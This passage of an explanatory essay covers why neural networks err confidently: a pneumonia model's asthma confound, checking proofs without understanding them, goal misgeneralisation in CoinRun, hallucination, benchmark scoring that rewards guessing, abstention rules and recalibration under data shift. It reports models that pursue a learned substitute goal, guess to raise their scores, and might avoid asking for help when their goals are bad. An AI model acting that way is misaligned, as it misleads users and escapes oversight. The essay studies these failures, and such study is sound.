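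A less accurate system, which learned readable rules, produced the surprising rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

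Some made-up numbers show what would have gone wrong. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die at home, and the hospital sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 8%. A model that assigns asthma patients a risk of 5% is perfectly calibrated on the records. But the hospital would send them all home, and out of every 1,000 there would be 250 deaths instead of 50. The model estimates

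P(death | asthma, treated as before)

and the decision depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home)

More data of the same kind would only make the first estimate more precise. A detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't help either, because each of these patients looks just like those in the records. The difference is in their treatment, which the decision itself changes. Premise 2 therefore has a second gap, apart from unfamiliar inputs, because a low loss shows that the predictions are good but not that decisions based on them are good.

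The project used logistic regression instead of the neural networks. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthma patients. What worried them was that they didn't know what else needed repair. (Nobody actually showed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern. The researchers inferred it from the fact that a simpler system had.)

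Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that people can read. It adds up a separate contribution from each of 46 attributes, such as age or temperature, plus a few contributions from pairs of attributes:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve that a doctor can look at and redraw. With an average risk near 10%, the sum starts at about −2.2. A very high fever adds roughly 1, which raises the risk to about 23%.

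The curves immediately showed the asthma pattern and two others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because these patients receive earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about either.

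The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on this dataset, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so making the model readable barely reduced its performance. That may not be true of images. The attributes in hospital data already have names, but a curve for the brightness of a single pixel would not help anyone understand a prediction.

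Whether the unrepaired model is wrong depends on who uses it. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a patient's care.

The asthma pattern passes Buckner's test of agreement between methods, since rules, logistic regression and the later model all found it, but it fails the test of intervention. The methods agreed because they all learned from records of the same hospital practice.

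### Checking instead of understanding

A defender of premise 4 can accept all this but reply that the pneumonia model lacked a good check, and that nobody would need to understand the model if it had one. Science has some strong examples of checks that work this way.

Protein-structure prediction is one example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had long tried to predict the shape from the chain. In the CASP competition, entrants predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold, a deep-learning system, won at its first attempt in 2018, with what Buckner describes as a 15% jump in accuracy. He speculates that such networks rely on complex patterns spread along the whole chain, much like non-robust features in images. Whether or not he is right, the organisers can judge the predictions against the measured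 structures without knowing how AlphaFold works.

A computer-checked proof is a stronger case, because the check covers the individual answer rather than an average. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, by working with the language model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument, instead of an ordinary paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day, before anyone could have read it.

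Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that such a check has to answer, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the announcement:

- Does the formal statement match the conjecture that mathematicians mean?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies the steps?

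According to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a Chinese news report, the statement came from Lean's standard mathematical library, where specialists in Lean and in number theory had already reviewed it. Dozens of researchers independently compiled the code and obtained identical proof files. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, two of which have formal guarantees of their own correctness.

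With a check like this, Claude's confidence no longer matters, because the checkers reject a wrong step however plausible it seems. A proof also doesn't have to be readable to be right. Torres notes that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online the same day, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

People still need to know what the theorem's statement means to answer Buzzard's first question, even though they don't need to follow the 17 million lines. The pneumonia models had no equivalent safeguard. They passed a test on held-out patients, but the test measured the wrong thing.

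### The objection that solving is a proxy

Many mathematicians do not think a checked answer is enough. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration written two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, because people needed new ideas to find it and then spent years simplifying and teaching them. The signatories fear that if machines produce true-or-false verdicts in large numbers, solutions will no longer bring understanding.

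Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb, and that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. He writes that understanding is "in some sense, a luxury". M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists that understanding is the aim, but objects that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

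The medallists argue that correctness isn't always the goal. This doesn't refute premise 4, because they don't dispute that a decision can be correct without anyone understanding why. How much their objection matters depends on the field. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, while a number theorist who learns only that a statement is certified true may have gained little to work with.

Unlike a check of past answers, understanding also carries over to new conditions. A doctor who knows why asthma patients survived can predict what would happen if the hospital sent them home, which nobody could predict from the AUC.

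### What can check an unfamiliar case

A test score such as AlphaFold's describes a method's average performance on a sample. It says little about a protein unlike any in the sample. A proof checker works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar theorems, because it examines the proof itself. For an OOD input, then, a substitute for understanding has to examine the individual case, and it can't rely on the patterns that the network learned. For some of the decisions above, the options are:

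| Decision | Possible check | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept a proof | Proof checker | People must confirm that the statement is the right one |
| Use a predicted protein structure | Measure the structure | Takes the laboratory work that the prediction was meant to save |
| Operate because of an unknown cancer marker | Follow the patient for years | The answer comes too late to guide the operation |
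| Send a pneumonia patient home | Randomised trial | Usually unethical, as Caruana and colleagues note |
| Steer at a bridge | Human driver | Has to react within moments |

Mathematics is unusual in having a precise definition of a correct answer. Nobody has written a formal specification of "panda" that a program could use to check a photograph. A person can check an ordinary photograph by looking at it, which is how we know the gibbon answer was wrong. People can't do this for Vedaldi's cancer marker, where the network is valuable only if it finds something doctors miss.

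A second network is an easy alternative, but it is not an independent check if it was trained on the same data. Many models trained on the pneumonia records could have made the same mistake about asthma. In cases like these, checking a decision can replace understanding it only if people can wait for the result or take a safe action in the meantime.

### Three ways to lack a reason

The phrase "no reason people understand" covers three situations, and they support the argument to different degrees.

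Every output has a cause, since anyone with the weights can repeat the arithmetic, but sometimes there is no reason to believe the output. Nakkiran's adversarial images contained no evidence for the wrong answers they produced, and a hugely magnified noise image contains none for the class to which a ReLU network assigns near-certain probability. Premise 5 is too broad, because some confident errors come from useful features that mislead, but others involve no useful feature. The premise is still right that such errors needn't mean that training failed to lower the loss.

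In other cases a reason exists, but no one has found it yet. The chest pain pattern was in the pneumonia data for two decades before people found it with a readable model. Premise 4 holds in such cases, but only for now, and it would be unwise to stop looking, because the reason may be a bad one.

Finally, there may be a reason that no person could follow. The Riemann proof may not be an example, even though nobody will read its 250,000 pages, because people can inspect every step and a shorter proof may exist. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean", and Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. It is hard to show that people could never understand a reason, because their failure to understand it so far could also mean that the explanation is merely difficult.

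Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, could help sort cases into these groups. Researchers can test whether a network relied on an internal feature by altering or removing it and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also look for the same feature in networks with other designs, as Buckner suggests. Such tests might have revealed the Humvee's dependence on grass before it reached the bridge.

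But interpretability alone can't establish that a feature will keep working. Removing the asthma feature from a network would show how much the predictions depended on it, but not what happens to asthma patients when a hospital sends them home. Caruana and colleagues stress that even their readable pneumonia model learned correlations, not causes. The model made a suspicious curve visible, but explaining it required someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

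## What a confident error shows about the objective and the decision rule

A confident wrong answer can come from at least four faults, and fixing one does little to fix the others. Training may have left the network's output on that input unconstrained. The training data may have lacked a fact necessary for the right answer. The network may have learned a different objective from the intended one. Or its outputs may have contained a useful warning, but the decision rule required an answer anyway.

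The error can look the same in all four cases. To find the fault, you have to change one thing and see whether the error changes with it.

| Fault | Example | Observation that would identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unconstrained output | Near-certainty about a noise image | Extra training on such inputs removes the confidence and leaves accuracy on familiar data unchanged |
| Missing fact | A wrong birthday for an obscure person | The fact is rare or absent in the training data, and adding it corrects the answer |
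| Wrong learned objective | A cat on a lawn classified as a dog | When the intended cue and a substitute point to different answers, the network consistently follows the substitute |
| Forced answer | A car that drives on at a 20% chance of a pedestrian | A different decision rule avoids the error with the same outputs |

Hein and colleagues found that training on noise images removed the high confidence on noise without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. This showed that the original objective had left the output on noise unconstrained.

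Asking a model the same question several times can hint that it never learned the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that had learned one wrong date would probably have repeated it, so DeepSeek-V3 may not have learned any date.

There are other faults besides these four. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered "2" or "3", although it almost certainly had the spelling available. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues therefore attribute the error mainly to the model being poorly suited to the task.

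### The agent that ran past the coin

A wrong learned objective is easier to see in an agent than in a classifier, because a series of actions reveals more than a single label. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

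The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and was then tested with the coin moved to random reachable places. It still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

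Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The score alone doesn't separate the two, and it can make goal misgeneralisation look like partial success, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it on its way through the level. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava.

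"Go right" and "go to the wall" were both possible substitutes that fit the training levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent's network had two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal. Someone inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

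Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path τ. One says that an agent pursued some reward R, and the other that a device d followed fixed responses to what was in front of it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. If the true reward is low but p_agent is larger on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. For an artificial path in a small grid that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative log probabilities were 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device, so the path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. For a path that mostly wandered at random, they were 72 and 69, which favours the device. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

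A more practical check is to score the agent on the suspected substitute goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this in a game where agents collect keys to open chests and only opening chests earns reward. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent that carries more than three keys is probably giving too much weight to keys. An agent that had only lost its abilities would collect few keys and open few chests.

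More varied training can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Such small changes don't always work. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese had been, unless the cheese was spread over quite a large region in training.

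The agent in the 2023 experiment instead kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there, and went back for coins that the standard agent missed. However, someone still had to supply levels where the two goals required different actions. An engineer who hasn't considered that the coin's position might be a problem won't know to vary it.

### The same probabilities, different decisions

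A forced answer is the easiest fault to test for, because the network can stay as it is. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs d and a right answer costs nothing. In these units, the earlier payoff rule is to give an answer with probability p of being right only if

p > 1 − d

Chow's reject rule, as engineers often call it, is to answer only when the probability of the most likely answer is above a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to a 1970 paper by Chow. No other rule makes fewer expected errors at the same rate of abstention. If a rule answers a question with a 60% chance of being right and abstains on one with an 80% chance, swapping the two lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2 without changing the abstention rate.

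Selective prediction applies this idea to trained models. The model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and engineers measure both its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its accuracy on those questions. Take 100 questions for which the model's probabilities are accurate: 40 answers at 95%, 30 at 80% and 30 at 60%. A right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. The last three columns give the expected total for different penalties:

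| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 100% | 80% | 60 | 20 | −100 |
| Answer at 80% or more | 70% | 89% | 54 | 38 | −10 |
| Answer at 95% or more | 40% | 95% | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Never answer | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy depends on the penalty for an error, even when the model's probabilities stay the same. The model should answer everything if the penalty is 1 point, drop its least certain answers if it is 3, and keep only the most certain if it is 9. At a penalty of 30, even answers with a 95% probability of being correct would lose points on average, so the model should abstain on every question.

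If abstaining on the least confident answers removes most of the errors, the decision rule was at fault. But if the model assigns its errors as much confidence as its correct answers, no threshold will separate them, and the fault arose before the decision rule was applied. An overconfident model offers the same trade-offs between coverage and accuracy as a calibrated one, as long as it assigns higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. Calibration matters for choosing a threshold that suits the harm an error would do.

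### From writing to classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces made-up facts to two of these faults. Models make these errors because facts are missing from the training data, and the errors persist partly because tests reward guessing.

The first part of their argument concerns the base model, which has learned only to imitate a large body of text. They show that the model would make errors even if all that text were true. They compare generating a statement with an easier task, called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier separates true statements from false ones. Half of the test cases are true statements from the training distribution, and the other half are false statements picked uniformly at random.

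Any base model can do this task. If V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

error rate of the base model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof adds up two kinds of misclassification. Suppose the classifier accepts a fraction a of the false statements. The base model gives each of these accepted statements a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with probability at least a.

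Suppose it also rejects true statements that make up a share b of real text. δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of real text. If δ is small, the model must also put about b of its probability on rejected statements. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to false ones. The model's error rate is therefore at least about a + b. The classifier's error rate is (a + b)/2, because true and false statements each make up half the test.

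A small δ is a weak form of calibration, and cross-entropy encourages it. The reason is similar to Błasiok and colleagues' argument. If δ were large, rescaling the probabilities of all accepted statements would be an easy way to lower the training loss.

### One mention of a birthday

A model cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the classifier can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so its error rate is near one half. The bound then implies that the base model will almost always be wrong when it names a date.

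How often such questions arise can be estimated from the facts that appear exactly once, a method due to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample are the only mention of that person's birthday, the chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is also about 20%. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound for N training examples, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

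error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so 2/|E| is about 0.5%. With a billion examples, the next term is also about 0.5%, and the bound is 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples, the bound is only 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it is below zero and gives no information. So 20% is a good approximation of the bound only when the dataset is very large and the base model has a small δ.

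The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. A program with a table of known answers and a calculator could output "I don't know" for everything else and never produce a falsehood. It would be a poor imitation of the training text, with a large δ.

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is inevitable for any language model. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. But their proof counts any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a model that abstains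 whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

### How grading rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train models further and compare them on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the answers. Abstaining always earns 0, while at least one of the finitely many possible answers has some chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance.

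Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 300, the first abstains and the second guesses, getting 30 right. The second model has the higher accuracy, 73% to 70%, although it gave 270 wrong answers and the first gave none. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give the second model 460 points and the first 700.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature on influential leaderboards, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" might still score less than a hallucination. The survey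 doesn't measure how much this incentive to guess changes what models do.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks instead of adding more tests for hallucination. Each question would state a confidence target t and the matching penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Stating the target matters because a model can't adapt to an unstated penalty. A model could do well at every target by answering only when its confidence exceeds that target, which they call behavioural calibration.

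According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, the lecturer Wei Xing objects that many users would soon leave if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, and that companies have little economic reason to pay for the extra computation. He may be right about consumer chatbots, but a developer could set a low confidence target for casual questions and a high one for medical advice.

### Models that are told the threshold

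Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. By November 2026, researchers outside the original team had begun to use them. According to Moon, the Nature version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, which is the same rule on another scale. In the paper's case study, four leading models abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question.

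Moon tested 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 short factual questions. At a target of 0.75, all of them also did worse than they would have by always abstaining. Their abstention rate depended much more on the reply format than on the target. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate from 20% to 91%, but with that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by only 0.8 percentage points.

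One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed them a proposed answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target. The main fault in this test was therefore in the decision rule.

An engineer can instead apply Chow's rule outside the model, by estimating each answer's probability of being right and discarding those below t. This guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers. Moon found that the external rule clearly beat the "I abstain" format at a target of 0.5 when the estimates were corrected using labelled answers from the test questions. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the external rule did worse than that format at a target of 0.75. Estimating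 confidence on unfamiliar questions therefore remains a problem even when the rule is applied outside the model.

### Asking for help

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes a research agenda based on the idea that systems should recognise unfamiliar situations and then act cautiously. They might ask a person for help, or take a safe action such as doing nothing until help arrives.

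He argues that better training can't replace caution. Suppose a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase there. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and all three fit its training data equally well. Engineers could add vases to the data, but they can't anticipate every object, and the world keeps changing. Constant supervision would resolve the ambiguity, but it would require too many people, and they may react too slowly. If the systems ask for help, one person could supervise many of them.

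A system with bad goals might avoid asking for help. Plaut accepts this, and says his approach is meant for training systems well, not for catching bad ones after deployment. He wants designers to make a system uncertain about its own objective, so that it has a reason to ask. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for a difficult version of the problem, in which the agent has no contact with the expert during training.

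All this depends on the system noticing that something is unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They paired the usual agent with an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins, and compared rules for when the expert should choose the next move. Asking the expert whenever the agent was unsure of its next action improved the score, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Its learned objective was to go right, so a coin halfway along gave it no reason to be unsure.

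Detectors of unusual inputs did better, especially when they used the agent's internal features instead of the screen image. But asking at random moments did about as well as the detectors, and significantly better than the rules based on the agent's uncertainty.

Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to find out how much better a rule could be. This would be impossible in a real unfamiliar situation. Both helpers did far better than every other method. The one given the screen asked for the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

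Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred this from the helper's choices, but it fits the earlier finding that the critic's estimates did not depend on the coin. If their conclusion is right, no detector that relies on those features could register that the coin had moved.

In Plaut's newer CoinRun results, the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The two best rules were to ask when the most probable action had a low probability, and to ask with a small fixed chance at every step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Asking with a fixed chance works because an agent that goes a long time without finishing a level will probably have asked by then. Plaut points out that this helps only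 because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the request could come too late.

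## Recalibrating confidence, and what happens when the data change

Engineers can correct an overconfident network's probabilities after training without changing its weights. They need labelled examples that the network was not trained on, because these show how often it is wrong on new inputs. The correction works well as long as later inputs come from the same distribution as those examples.

### Fitting one number

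Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999, handles two classes. It takes the logit z of one class and replaces the usual probability σ(z) with

q = σ(az + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The number a stretches or shrinks all the logits, and b moves them all towards one class. Temperature scaling keeps only the stretching and works for any number of classes:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
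2. Run it on held-out labelled examples and record the logits.
3. Find the single positive number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest cross-entropy on those examples when it divides every logit.
4. For each new input, divide the logits by T before applying softmax.

With T = 2, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the cat's probability falls from 67% to 51%. T is chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. The earlier two-class network had a logit gap of 8 on every input, 99.97% confidence and 90% accuracy. Its held-out loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, so the fitted T is 8/2.2, or about 3.6, which lowers the network's confidence to 90%.

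Minimising cross-entropy a second time can repair a problem that arose from minimising it the first time. The classical explanation, given in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026), is that the second minimisation fits a single number, which, unlike a network's many weights, is unlikely to overfit the examples used to fit it.

They also prove that there is exactly one best temperature if the network gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, lowering the temperature always lowers the loss, so the procedure pushes confidence towards 100%. A network with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 examples, so calibrating on a small held-out set can make overconfidence worse. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so the correction can never raise confidence.

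Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several alternatives. One was matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of fitted weights and adds a fitted constant for each class.

| Network and data | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, matrix scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
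| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | did not converge |
| Text network, 20 Newsgroups | 8.0% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Text network, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

Matrix scaling overfitted on CIFAR-100 because it has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes, and there were only 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. A version with one scaling factor per class learned nearly the same factor for every class, so most of the miscalibration in these networks was overconfidence that all classes shared to about the same degree.

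### The errors stay where they are

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number. This keeps them in the same order, so the network picks the same classes as before and makes the same errors. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a predicted class. Platt scaling, which replaces a logit z with az + b, can change the class because it adds b. With a = 1 and b = −1, a logit of 0.5 gives a probability of 38% instead of 62%, which changes the predicted class if the threshold is 50%.

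With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of answers by confidence either. A wrong answer with a gap of 8 still has higher confidence than a right one with a gap of 6, so the trade-off between coverage and accuracy stays the same. (With more classes the ranking can change somewhat.)

A perfect ECE can also hide a group of inputs on which the network nearly always fails. Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 answers, all at 90% confidence:

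| Inputs | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 950 | 893 | 94% |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The whole set is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration has nothing to correct. But one of the unfamiliar answers has a 14% chance of being right, not 90%. Each answer belongs to many groups, and predictions can be calibrated across one group but not another.

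If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the earlier rule is to answer when confidence is above 75%, so the classifier answers everything and scores 900 − 300 = 600 points. If it abstained on the 50 unfamiliar inputs, it would score 893 − 171 = 722. If unfamiliar inputs later make up half the total, accuracy falls to 54% while confidence stays at 90%.

The same thing happens with real networks. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to a mixture of 76 versions of the ImageNet test images, one clean and 75 corrupted, for example with noise. The network was much better calibrated on the mixture than on many of the individual versions.

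### Corruption, then clouds

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of what happens when the data change after recalibration. They fitted the temperature on clean images, then damaged the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of severity. In a third dataset, which recorded whether people clicked on 37 million online advertisements, they replaced some of each record's categories with random ones. The table also includes an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

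| Data | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, median corruption | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median corruption | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Advertisements, median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |

Temperature scaling still improved calibration on damaged photographs because it lowered confidence on all inputs. But it removed a smaller share of the calibration error when the damage was worse. On CIFAR-10, it removed 61% at the median and 38% at the upper quartile. On the advertisements, it made calibration slightly worse.

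A temperature fitted on clean data can be too low for blurred data, as the two-class network shows. Suppose blur cuts the network's accuracy from 90% to 60% but leaves the logit gap at 8. The right temperature then rises from 3.6 to about 20, which could not have been determined from the clean images.

A more recent study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit. It tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of features) on four datasets of satellite and aerial images. Eight had been trained on such images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features, fitted a temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, and then added simulated clouds to the test images.

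On clean images, average accuracy was 84%, and average ECE was below 4% for both groups of trained encoders. At the third of five cloud levels, accuracy fell to 34%. The ECE of the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images was 40.0% without temperature scaling and 40.3% with it. For those trained on ordinary photographs, it was 24.1% without scaling and 25.1% with it.

Testing calibration on clean images didn't even help to choose an encoder. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by ECE on clean images and again on cloudy ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Abstaining on the least confident tenth of the answers raised accuracy less and less as the clouds thickened, until it made no difference.

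Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the satellite encoders' features react too little to image corruption. These features changed less than those of the other encoders but lost just as much information about the right answer, so the classifier received familiar-looking features and stayed confident. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found that features shrank on unfamiliar photographs. The evidence from the satellite encoders is only a correlation, though, and Panopticon's features barely changed even though it was the least overconfident encoder.

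The clouds were artificial, and at the highest level they covered the whole image. No classifier could be expected to do well on those images, but a well-calibrated one would have had low confidence.

### What a correction has to know

Several methods try to keep confidence accurate after the data change. Each replaces the missing labels from the new conditions with some other information:

| Method | Data it needs | What has to be true |
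| --- | --- | --- |
| Refitting T | Labelled examples from the new conditions | Later inputs resemble those examples |
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions | The same input still has the same label probabilities, and the old data include inputs like the new ones |
| Expectation Consistency Loss | Unlabelled inputs from the new conditions | The same input still has the same label probabilities |
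| Multi-domain temperature scaling | Labelled examples from several earlier conditions | The new conditions resemble a mixture of the earlier ones |
| TrustMix | Nothing from the new conditions | Errors become more common with distance from the training data |

Importance weighting counts each old example in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

If unfamiliar inputs rise from 5% to 50% in the earlier example, each unfamiliar answer gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and each familiar one a weight of 0.50/0.95 = 0.526. The 7 right answers on unfamiliar inputs then count as 70, and the 893 on familiar inputs count as 470. The total is 540 out of 1,000, so the method correctly estimates an accuracy of 54% without any new labels.

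However, half of that estimate depends on just 50 answers, and if the old data had contained no unfamiliar inputs, there would have been nothing to weight. The ratio is also hard to estimate for images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) note in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that the method is unstable when the ratios are large.

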